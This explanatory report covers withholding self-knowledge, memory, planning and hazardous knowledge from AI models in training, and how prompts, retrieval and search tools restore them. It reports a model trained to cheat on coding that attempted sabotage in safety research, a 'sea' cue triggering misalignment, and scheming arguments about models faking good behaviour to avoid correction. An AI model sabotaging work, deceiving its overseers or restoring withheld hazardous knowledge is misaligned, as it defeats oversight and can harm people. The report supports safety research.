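# How prompts, tools and agent software can restore capabilities withheld from AI models in training

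## What does it mean to withhold a capability in training, and why do it?

A withheld capability is an ability or body of knowledge that a developer deliberately keeps out of an AI model during training. Several developers already do this with dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Some researchers would extend the practice to abilities that could make a model harder to supervise: knowledge of what it is, memory that lasts from one session to the next, and planning over long periods. They mostly want to delay these abilities so that methods for aligning models (getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend) can improve first. However, a model in use also receives instructions, documents and tools, any of which may restore what training left out.

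In a small example of this from early 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained a language model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI (*Alignment Pretraining*). Their keyword filter removed any document containing terms such as "OpenAI", "large language model" or "Skynet", and any document that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "deceives". It flagged 9.30% of the main training text. They then gave the model short scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They began each one with a sentence such as "You are an AI assistant", so a model that had read very little about AI was told in its prompt that it was one.

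On the questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a matching model trained on unfiltered text. The filter therefore changed the model's behaviour, and the change persisted despite the prompt. But the prompt also supplied the fact that a developer trying to delay self-knowledge would most want to withhold. Tice and colleagues were testing whether reading about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly, and they deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in place, so the prompt didn't undermine their experiment. However, prompts in commercial products very often open with the same kind of sentence.

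### What a released model works with

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that store the knowledge and abilities a model has before anyone gives it any input. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. A shorter phase, called post-training, then turns the model into an assistant. The weights usually stay fixed after release. Everything else the model receives or works through is its deployment context.

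An airline might build a customer-service assistant on a model rented from an AI developer. The airline writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the customer's message that describes the model's role and purpose. A chat template, which is a fixed set of markers, divides the conversation into turns. When a customer asks about a refund, retrieval software finds the relevant rules in the airline's files and copies them into the model's input. The model can also call tools, such as a web search or the booking system, and their output returns to the model as text. If the airline saves notes on each customer and feeds them back to the model later, those notes are external memory. The scaffold is the software that connects these parts. It runs the model in a loop, gives it tools, splits a job into steps and tracks which are done.

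Prompts, tools and agent software don't change the model's weights. The model uses the information they provide through in-context learning, the ability to apply information or examples in the input without further training.

That context comes from several sources. The developer supplies the chat template and often some standing instructions. The airline, as deployer, adds its own prompt, files and tools. Customers type questions and upload documents. Web searches bring in pages that neither company wrote. The input may also include notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. Only the developer decided to withhold a capability, and the other people involved may not know that it did.

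Researchers therefore need two kinds of test. A closed-book test asks questions with no relevant information in the input, and so measures what the weights hold. An open-book test supplies the information. Comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one on both tests gives the surviving gap:

surviving gap = (difference between the two models with the same context) ÷ (difference between them without it)

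Suppose the unrestricted model scores 80 closed-book and the restricted one scores 50. Given the same documents, they score 85 and 79. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6, so the surviving gap is 6/30, or 20%. The rest of this section covers the denominator, which is how large a difference training can make when the models are given no context.

### Why delay self-knowledge, memory and planning

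The main argument for delay comes from work on models that might game their own training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He lists three prerequisites. The model must have situational awareness (also called self-knowledge in this report), meaning that it understands what it is, how its training works and what situation it is in. Its goals must extend beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. And it must aim at high reward because it expects this to bring power to itself or other AIs later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed and situationally aware model trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

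A model that lacks any one of the prerequisites cannot scheme in this sense, and the first two look like things a developer might influence. Consider a coding model that has acquired the goal of getting as much of its own code as possible into use over the coming decade. While it does not know that it is in training, it will sometimes neglect its task to pursue that goal and score badly, and the next update will weaken the goal. Once it understands the training process, it can do the task well in order to keep the goal, so training no longer corrects it. Carlsmith argues that before a model has situational awareness, training penalises such goals whenever they reduce its reward. He suggests using that period for more intensive adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train against it.

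Delaying a model's self-knowledge is meant to help in two ways. Within one training run, it gives developers a period when the model's good behaviour is better evidence of its goals, because the model does not yet know enough to fake it. Across generations of models, it gives researchers months or years to improve their tests and learn to detect when self-knowledge appears. The first benefit depends on the order in which a model gains abilities, and is lost if the model gains self-knowledge early by any route. The second depends on calendar time, so even an imperfect restriction may provide some of it.

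Planning is a candidate because of the second prerequisite. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton points out that a deceptive model must value what it could achieve after escaping oversight more than what it could achieve before. This requires goals that reach far into the future, since pretraining is very long and oversight would probably stay strong well beyond it. Wheaton uses this point to argue that such deception is unlikely anyway, but the same point implies that a model whose goals reach no further than the present task has little reason to wait for a better moment. Carlsmith also names training on shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to lower the risk. Self-knowledge and planning also support each other. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, who studies self-knowledge in language models, argues that an agent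 that doesn't understand its own abilities and limits will find it very hard to make complicated plans.

The case for delaying lasting memory is less direct, and lasting memory is not on Carlsmith's list. A model that starts every session blank has to work out its situation from that session alone. Lasting memory would let it collect small clues over many sessions about which conversations are tests, and carry a half-finished plan from one session to the next. This is an inference from how scheming would have to work, and no experiment described in this section measures the effect.

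The strength of this argument depends on how likely scheming is, and Carlsmith estimates a 25% chance of it under the conditions he describes. He thinks it is worth exploring ways to keep models from gaining self-knowledge, but he doesn't count on them working. He expects advanced models to learn both general facts about machine learning and particular facts about themselves by default.

### Proposals for leaving it out

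The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out the fullest early version of the idea in a 2023 post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. He argues that to deceive its overseers, a model would have to know that it is a model in training, how that training works, how deployment differs from it, what behaviour the overseers hope to see, and roughly how their detection methods work. Ordinary web text contains much of this information, and a model could hardly work it out from nothing, so the easy remedy is to remove the documents that contain it. The crudest version of the proposal would drop the main alignment research forums and the machine-learning papers on the leading preprint server, which Millidge guesses hold about 80% of the relevant material.

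Millidge anticipates several objections. One is that developers want AI systems to help with alignment research, and a model that has never seen the subject will be a poor assistant. He proposes training without the material, screening the finished model for safety, and only then fine-tuning a specialised version on alignment research under close watch. He would keep some information, such as the exact protocols for testing models, even from that version. Another objection is that research papers are high-quality text, so removing them might weaken the model in general. Millidge expected the loss to be small, and the 2026 experiment gives him some support. After identical post-training, the filtered model of Tice and colleagues averaged 0.48 across seven standard benchmarks and the unfiltered one 0.49, although the filter had removed almost a tenth of the text. Those models had 6.9 billion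 parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and were not asked to do AI research. The objection most relevant to this report is that a sufficiently capable model could infer the missing facts from what remains. Millidge concedes that this may be true, but argues that filtering takes little effort and is worth trying while nobody knows.

Readers of the post thought removing whole sites was too crude. One suggested having a language model search the corpus for narrow topics, such as how developers plan to test AIs for deception, and Millidge agreed that this could work. Another asked for a benchmark of how much a model knows about alignment, because without one, nobody could tell whether a filter had worked.

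A forum commenter responding to Carlsmith suggested instead stopping the training data at an early date. A model whose text ends in 2020 has no accurate account of the systems that came after. The commenter would go further and end the data in 2000, then use post-training to teach the model that it is human. A date cutoff is attractive in practice because a date is far easier to check than a topic, and nobody needs to build a classifier. But a model cut off in 2000 would lack a quarter of a century of science, software and news, which any useful product would have to supply through retrieval. The model would also have to keep believing it was human despite every prompt and document that implied otherwise. The commenter acknowledged that models better at inference might need even earlier cutoffs.

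Teams that built filters to prevent dangerous misuse have since suggested also filtering text that could help a model deceive people or evade oversight. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) propose removing research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming, deception or sabotage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) mention text about honeypots (tests that offer a model fake opportunities to misbehave) and about monitoring a model's written reasoning, and they expect their results to carry over to such text. A forum essay, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, argues mainly for leaving out knowledge of cyberattacks and biological risks, but lists AI safety as another subject developers might exclude.

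A finding from the experiment that opened this section counts against all of these. When Tice and colleagues left the AI text in and added synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, making up about 1% of the training data, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Filtering alone had lowered them to 31%. Many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and turning it down, and a filtered model never reads such examples. Adding text therefore improved behaviour more than removing it did. The argument for withholding has to rest on the other aim, keeping a model ignorant of how its overseers work. Tice and colleagues grant that filtering may still be needed there, for example to remove detailed discussions of reasoning monitors, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

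### How developers leave a capability out

The methods below all come from work on factual subjects such as medicine, biology and weapons. It is unclear whether they would work as well for withholding a model's knowledge of itself, because facts about AI appear in far more places than facts about virology.

The most straightforward method is document filtering. A developer describes the unwanted content, trains a classifier to score documents against that description, drops every document above a chosen score, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method to withhold knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one that did nearly as well on sample documents. They then trained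 pairs of models, one on filtered text and the other on the same amount of unfiltered text, and gave both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

The reported 33% reduction is in accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing earns 25%, so the above-chance score fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction probably lies between 28% and 39%. The filtered model kept two-thirds of an above-chance score that was already small. It showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose. A stricter threshold would have removed more, at some risk to the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology.

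Whole documents are a blunt unit, because a harmless page can contain one harmful paragraph. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from the odd quoted phrase. They therefore filter tokens, the words and word fragments that a model actually processes. As a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject they chose medicine, and their procedure ran as follows:

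1. They took an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had already broken down into interpretable features, and picked out about 600 features that respond to medical content.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.
3. They trained a small, cheap classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training corpus.
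4. They trained new models that either saw the medical tokens but never learned to predict them (loss masking), or saw a blank placeholder in their place (removal).

Removing the tokens worked best. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it produced a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, meaning that an ordinary model could predict such text equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering out whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss outside medicine except a slight one in biology. Their free answers to health questions were roughly ten times less likely to be correct, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger systems, though even the largest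 model tested was far smaller than commercial ones.

Any filter is most vulnerable to errors in labelling. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses some useful knowledge.

In unlearning, the developer trains the model on everything, then trains it further to suppress the unwanted part. One leading technique, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of the target subject while holding the others steady. It takes a small fraction of the computation of a new training run, and in closed-book tests it can look better than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the RMU model was at first substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But it recovered quickly with retraining. At the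 largest size, it needed one-thirteenth as much medical text as the token-removal model to catch up with an ordinary model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise distinguishes unlearning, which may suppress a behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge, from the filtering in the Deep Ignorance experiments, where the models never acquired the knowledge. Closed-book scores cannot distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge, so researchers also measure how much retraining it takes to undo a restriction.

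A fourth approach lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. A sample of articles labelled as something else passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. All remaining text trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. For any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. Restoring its biology ability took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a strictly filtered model,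 compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

This method is attractive because it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text tends to update them too, so the knowledge collects where the developer can delete it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version that adds a separate module for each restricted subject, including virology and cybersecurity. With half the labels missing, the modular model predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. These figures use a different measure from the 7,000-fold slowdown, and they look mild partly because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is skill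 with English, which none of these methods removes. The suppression grew stronger with model size in runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The modules also make it easier to delay a capability, because switching one back on restores the model's ability in that subject to its ordinary level. A developer could hold a module back until its tests were ready and then return it without training a new model. But Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

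*DETER* (November 2026) tests whether a developer can use, during pretraining, the text that filtering would remove, to make the subject harder to learn later. It mainly compares this approach with ordinary filtering.

Filtering documents by topic will not keep out long-range planning or lasting memory, because neither is a topic that documents are about. A developer has to restrict the training tasks instead, by training a model only on jobs that finish within a short episode, basing its reward on nothing that happens afterwards, and clearing its notes between episodes. Training then never rewards the model for carrying anything over. Carlsmith recommends using short tasks but expects developers to resist, because they will have incentives to train models deliberately on long horizons. Short tasks also don't guarantee short-term goals, since a model may pick up longer-term ones by accident.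 The experiments above measured what models know about medicine, biology and weapons, so they provide no figure comparable to the 33% or the 7,000-fold slowdown for how far ahead a model can plan.

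## How can a model use something its training left out?

Through in-context learning, a model can use an idea that its training left out if the input explains it, because the model still has the general abilities to read a definition, follow an argument and copy the pattern of an example. It may then answer questions much as if it had been trained on the subject.

Suppose a developer removes every description of canal locks from a model's training data. If a user asks the model how a lock lifts a boat, it may answer about door locks. The user then briefly describes a chamber between a higher and a lower stretch of canal, with a watertight gate at each end and valves that let water in from above or out below. The model learned plenty about water, gates and boats in training, so it can work out things the description doesn't state. A boat going up must enter while the water in the chamber is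 low, the two gates must never be open together, and each passage drains some water from the upper canal, so a busy route needs a reservoir near the top. The description doesn't need the word "lock" either, so a filter that searches prompts for that word could miss it.

The model still lacks facts that it can't work out from the description or its general knowledge, such as who built the first lock or how wide the locks are on a particular canal.

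### The "ununlearning" argument

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) named this effect, and made the argument based on it, in *UnUnlearning*. The paper is about developers who use unlearning to stop a model from doing something, such as helping to make weapons. It defines ununlearning as using in-context learning to give a model knowledge that a developer removed or that it never learned. Because the definition includes knowledge the model never learned, the argument applies to data filtering as well as unlearning.

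Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can build from them. Their toy example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer forbids tigers and deletes the concept perfectly, all six axioms survive because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then restore the concept by mentioning a big striped cat. The developer could delete "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

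They write the result as

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Here M is the original model, X̂ is the forbidden knowledge, and M̂ is the model after unlearning. With the right prompt, M̂ gives about the same outputs as M on the forbidden subject.

At best, unlearning leaves a model as if it had never seen the material, and a user can still teach it that material in a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which checks a model's inputs and outputs, for as long as people use the model. They don't expect filtering to be complete, because the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model declines to explain one particular recipe, a malicious user can infer that the recipe is worth finding.

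The paper contains no experiments, so the formula only describes what a capable model could do. It applies only if the model has kept the relevant axioms and can reason well enough to combine them. Shumailov and colleagues state both conditions in their main example, where a model can derive a bomb recipe from a description of what a bomb is, provided that it retains enough knowledge of chemistry. They also acknowledge that some tasks are hard to perform from a description alone.

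Someone must also supply the description, and this requirement protects some subjects much better than others. A person who can describe a dangerous synthesis in useful detail already has much of what the developer was trying to withhold. But a company that writes "You are an AI model" at the top of a system prompt needs no special knowledge and means no harm. The axioms behind self-knowledge, such as what a computer, a company or a test is, are also far too common to remove. Shumailov and colleagues did not discuss self-knowledge, but their argument seems to apply to it more strongly than to weapons.

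### Facts, skills and dispositions

A person can state both axioms and theorems in words. Many capabilities also involve skills (abilities to carry out a task reliably) and dispositions (tendencies to act one way when other ways are possible).

A single sentence in a prompt can give a model a missing fact, such as today's date, its own name or the result of an experiment, and the model can use it immediately. Skills are harder to supply this way. A method and some worked examples may be enough for a model that already has the component skills. But a model without them must learn them all from the prompt, which can't make up for the millions of small adjustments that training would have made to its weights.

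A prompt can state a disposition in as few as two words, such as "be honest", but how far a model follows it depends on its training. The filtered and unfiltered models of Tice and colleagues, for instance, behaved differently under the same prompts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans describes a model whose training at Anthropic had taught it to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used it to help with real safety research, it attempted sabotage, although its training had covered a much narrower kind of bad behaviour.

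Context can also trigger a disposition that is already in the weights. In a summary of the Evans interview, Qureshi describes an experiment that mixed harmful seafood recipes with ordinary recipes in a model's training data. The model generally behaved normally, but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the subject wasn't food. The word "sea" resembled the setting in which the model had learned bad behaviour, but didn't describe any such behaviour. A developer who tests for an unwanted tendency and finds nothing may therefore not have used the right cue.

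Of the three capabilities that researchers propose to delay, self-knowledge and memory of earlier sessions consist largely of facts, while long-range planning is mainly a skill. Whether a model would use any of them against its overseers depends on its disposition. If the distinction between facts and skills holds, a prompt should restore self-knowledge most easily and planning least easily, but this is an inference, and the experiments below cover only programming and general knowledge.

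### A model from 1930 tries to write Python

The clearest test of how far text can replace practice uses a model trained on no computer programs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its cutoff resembles the early one that a forum commenter suggested for safety reasons, but Levine and colleagues built the model to study how models generalise. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

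They tested a series of such pairs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The prompt also contained a few other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples to learn from. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This generous standard shows whether a model can write a correct program at all, but a model that solves a problem may still fail on 99 of its 100 attempts.

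Even so, the vintage models did much worse than the modern ones. Levine and colleagues give the scores only in a chart whose scale stops at 25% of problems. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the problem asked for a function to decode it. The model copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which the model could well have learned from pre-1931 mathematics. This looks like ununlearning applied to a skill, with the model using syntax from the prompt to express an idea it already had, but it worked only when the idea could be expressed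 in one edit.

The scores rose slowly but steadily as the models grew, so withholding a skill probably offers less protection in a larger model. It is hard to estimate how much less, because nobody seems to have extended the trend to larger models. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. But in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. In a comparison from June, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the next largest model after talkie had 7.24 billion parameters.

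Missing code may not explain the whole gap between the twins. Old text has to be scanned, and the scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, training on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Still, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The gap on knowledge tests roughly halved once the researchers dropped questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930. Programming was a much larger and more specific weakness.

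Practice did more to close the gap. The model card *talkie-1930-coder*, on Hugging Face, describes a version of talkie that an outside developer fine-tuned on 100,000 recorded attempts at software-engineering tasks. On 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in existing software, it solved an average of 20, or 4.48%. The modern twin scored 5.75% after the same kind of fine-tuning, according to *talkie-web-coder*, a listing by the hosting company Featherless. Each score has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the two are close. But this test is much harder than HumanEval, and two models that fail about 95% of the time have little room to differ. The result fits the view that skills come from practice, and it shows that a customer who is allowed to fine-tune a model may be able to remove a restriction that prompting can't.

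Talkie also shows how hard it is to enforce even a date cutoff. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list some New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can state some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

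Post-training feedback alone can give a model a style that no document in its training data contained. To turn talkie into a conversation partner without modern chat transcripts, Levine and colleagues drew their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and after this stage the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in listicles. A developer trying to keep a model unaware of modern AI would therefore have to check the judging model as well as the training text.

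### Unlearning that damages reading

Shumailov and colleagues assumed that a model can still reason about a subject after unlearning, which isn't always true. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use forgotten facts when the prompt supplied them. They used a standard benchmark of biographies of invented authors, so the models couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else. They started with models that had learned the biographies, applied six unlearning methods to 5% of the biographies, and asked questions about the forgotten authors with and without the answer in the prompt.

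All six methods damaged the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT. When the prompt included the answer, its scores fell by 15.5% to 100%. One question was where an author called Hina Ameen grew up, and the prompt included the answer, Karachi. After one method, the model's answer was Tokyo. After RMU, the scrambling method described earlier, it produced a string of meaningless letters.

Peng and colleagues think this happens because unlearning penalises the representations connected with the forgotten material, and the model uses the same representations when it reads about that material. They therefore added a third term to the usual two. In simplified form, the training minimises

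−λ_f × (error on the forgotten facts) + λ_r × (error on everything else) + λ_c × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The first term rewards the model for failing to recall the forgotten facts, and the second protects its other knowledge. The third compares the new model's answers with the original model's when both have the relevant text in the prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another, so this term trains the new model to use the text in the prompt as the original did. The λs set the weight of each term.

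This repaired almost all of the damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by another language model, RMU's answers with supplied text rose from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.05 to 0.97 on the larger Qwen3-8B. Without the text, both models still scored 0.01 or less. With a second method, NPO, Gemma's score with the text rose from 0.81 to 0.98, but its score without the text also rose from 0.19 to 0.25, which means the model forgot slightly less. Scores were lower when the supplied text was long or contained contradictions. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

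Peng and colleagues had copyrighted books and personal records in mind. A publisher might want a novel removed from a model's memory while a reader still wants help with the copy she owns. A model that can't use supplied text about what it has forgotten can't give her that help. For a developer who wants to withhold a dangerous subject, the same defect looks like extra protection, and repairing it would make ununlearning easier. Relying on the defect would be risky, though, because it varies greatly between methods and arose by accident in tests where nobody was trying to get around it. RMU, which blocked the use of supplied text most completely, is also the method that Rathi and Radford found quick to reverse by retraining. A later section covers attempts to deliberately train a model not to use supplied text.

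### Models that keep their facts outside the weights

A few research groups have tried to build models that hold as few facts as possible, so that the models would rely on documents that people can check and update. These are the closest existing experiments to withholding knowledge on all subjects.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with numbered placeholders. A placeholder stayed the same throughout one document but had no link to other documents, so the model could learn how sentences about presidents work without learning who was president. Their software missed roughly one name in eight, and they left dates and numbers unchanged. For each model trained on the altered text, they trained an ordinary one on the original.

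At 3 billion parameters and with no help, the ordinary model correctly answered 40.3% of the questions on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and the knowledgeless model answered 3.8%. Given the relevant text, the ordinary model scored 46.8% and the knowledgeless model 49.8%. The knowledgeless model went from 36.5 points behind to 3 points ahead, so the surviving gap was about −8% of the original. The knowledgeless models also did better on fact-checking and everyday reasoning tests, and they kept their advantage when they had to search Wikipedia for the evidence.

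Cohen and colleagues think this happens because a model with few facts of its own learns to depend on the text it receives. An ordinary model may ignore a document that conflicts with its memory. The models they tested were small and trained on at most 20 billion tokens of text, and the researchers fine-tuned each one on practice questions before testing it, which gave it more help than a prompt alone would. Even so, removing facts left the models' ability to read intact and may have strengthened it, which is bad news for a developer who hopes a model in use will stay ignorant of what its training left out.

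In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University (2025) used one model to mark specific facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and stored them in a database. A second model learned when to look up an entry and how to continue the sentence afterwards, but it was not trained to predict the entry itself. Rathi and Radford used the same technique, loss masking, to withhold medical knowledge, but here the model can retrieve the withheld facts from the database.

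*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the design, now called a limited memory language model. The model looks up short passages of text in a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. A version with 360 million parameters scored 31.4 on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA with the store and 6.0 without it. An ordinary model of the same size, with no store, scored 7.5. On a test of completing factual statements, the limited memory model scored 47.4 with the store and still scored 27.4 without it, so some of the facts were in its weights or were easy to guess.

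In one respect, these designs make it much simpler to withhold facts. Zhao and colleagues removed the forgetting benchmark's invented authors by deleting their entries from the database. Without further training, the model then behaved like one that had never learned about them, and it kept its other abilities. A developer could withhold a whole subject this way and restore it later by adding the entries, as with Roland and colleagues' removable modules.

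But the restriction would then depend on who controls the store. A deployer who can edit the store can put the missing entries back, and a user who can't edit it may paste the facts into a prompt. Feldman and colleagues recommend combining their store with ordinary retrieval, which would add a second route to the same information. An empty store also wouldn't remove a skill, because the design leaves general abilities in the weights. For a developer who wants to delay a factual capability, the store's main advantage is that its entries are readable text linked to their source documents, so an auditor could check exactly which facts it makes available.

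## How much withheld knowledge do retrieval and web search restore?

When a search tool puts the right page into a model's input, most of the difference between a restricted model and an unrestricted one usually disappears. Two sets of experiments measured this. In the first, researchers filtered biology out of the training data, then gave the trained models the passage they needed. In the second, researchers gave unlearned models search tools, and the models had to find the answers themselves. The remaining gap in the second set ranged from 2% to more than 100%, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

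### Filtered models with the passage in front of them

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. To build the filter, they used an existing language model to extract 6,178 distinctive terms from about 15,000 research papers. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. All the models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens.

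They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly and the strongly filtered one 39.9%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, nearly a third of the test. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. On four tests of general ability, the filtered model averaged 55.5% and the unfiltered one 56.1%.

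O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had also removed practice at multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that touched on the forbidden subject. Both models improved by about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the difference between them stayed the same.

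All of these tests were closed-book. For an open-book comparison, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question had to have one answer that an expert would know without seeing the paper. The question also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues show the scores as bars on a chart, so the exact gap between the filtered and unfiltered models isn't available. *Deep Ignorance*, a companion article from EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book version and only slightly below the unfiltered model on the open-book version. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may need some knowledge in the weights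 as well as the text in the prompt.

This test strongly favours retrieval. EleutherAI compares it to a search system that always finds the right passage and never returns anything noisy, misleading or contradictory. The questions were also meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show whether the filtered model could use the abstract for harder work, such as noticing a mistake in it or combining it with a second paper.

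Even so, the abstract worked far better than other attempts to restore the knowledge, because it contained the missing fact. When the researchers put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, which showed the format but didn't contain the answers being tested, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers also retrained the filtered models for 17 hours, or roughly 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of papers on the filtered subject. The models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. Only the models with an additional safeguard called circuit breaking failed the open-book test, and they passed it once the researchers had also retrained them.

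O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps control of its model could filter a subject out of the weights, keep documents about it in a separate database, and connect that database only for users it trusts. But someone who downloads a model's weights can connect whatever documents they like.

### Unlearned models that have to search

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model find the right passage itself, whereas in the open-book test the researchers had already found it. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who filtered weapons data at Anthropic.) They started with a common situation in which a developer releases a model after unlearning and another company builds it into a product with web search. The developer doesn't control which tools that company adds.

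Chen and colleagues used two standard unlearning tests. RWKU covers famous people, and they used its first 100 targets. MUSE Books covers the Harry Potter novels. They tested small Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions once on its own and once as an agent, running in a scaffold that let it call tools before answering. The tools included web search, Wikipedia search, a page reader and two local databases, one with passages from the novels and one with summaries about public figures. They prompted the model to use tools when it was unsure.

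On RWKU, the score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response, in the right order. If the correct answer is "Portland, Maine" and the model writes only "Portland", it scores 50%. A high score on the forget set, the questions about material the model was meant to forget, means that the model has revealed that material.

The main unlearning method was NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains the model to be less likely than the original to produce the answers it is meant to forget. On MUSE Books, NPO cut the 4-billion-parameter model's forget-set score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it back to 29.8, recovering 71% of the loss. On RWKU, NPO cut the score from 57.7 to 44.6, and tools raised it to 68.6, which is 10.9 points above the original score.

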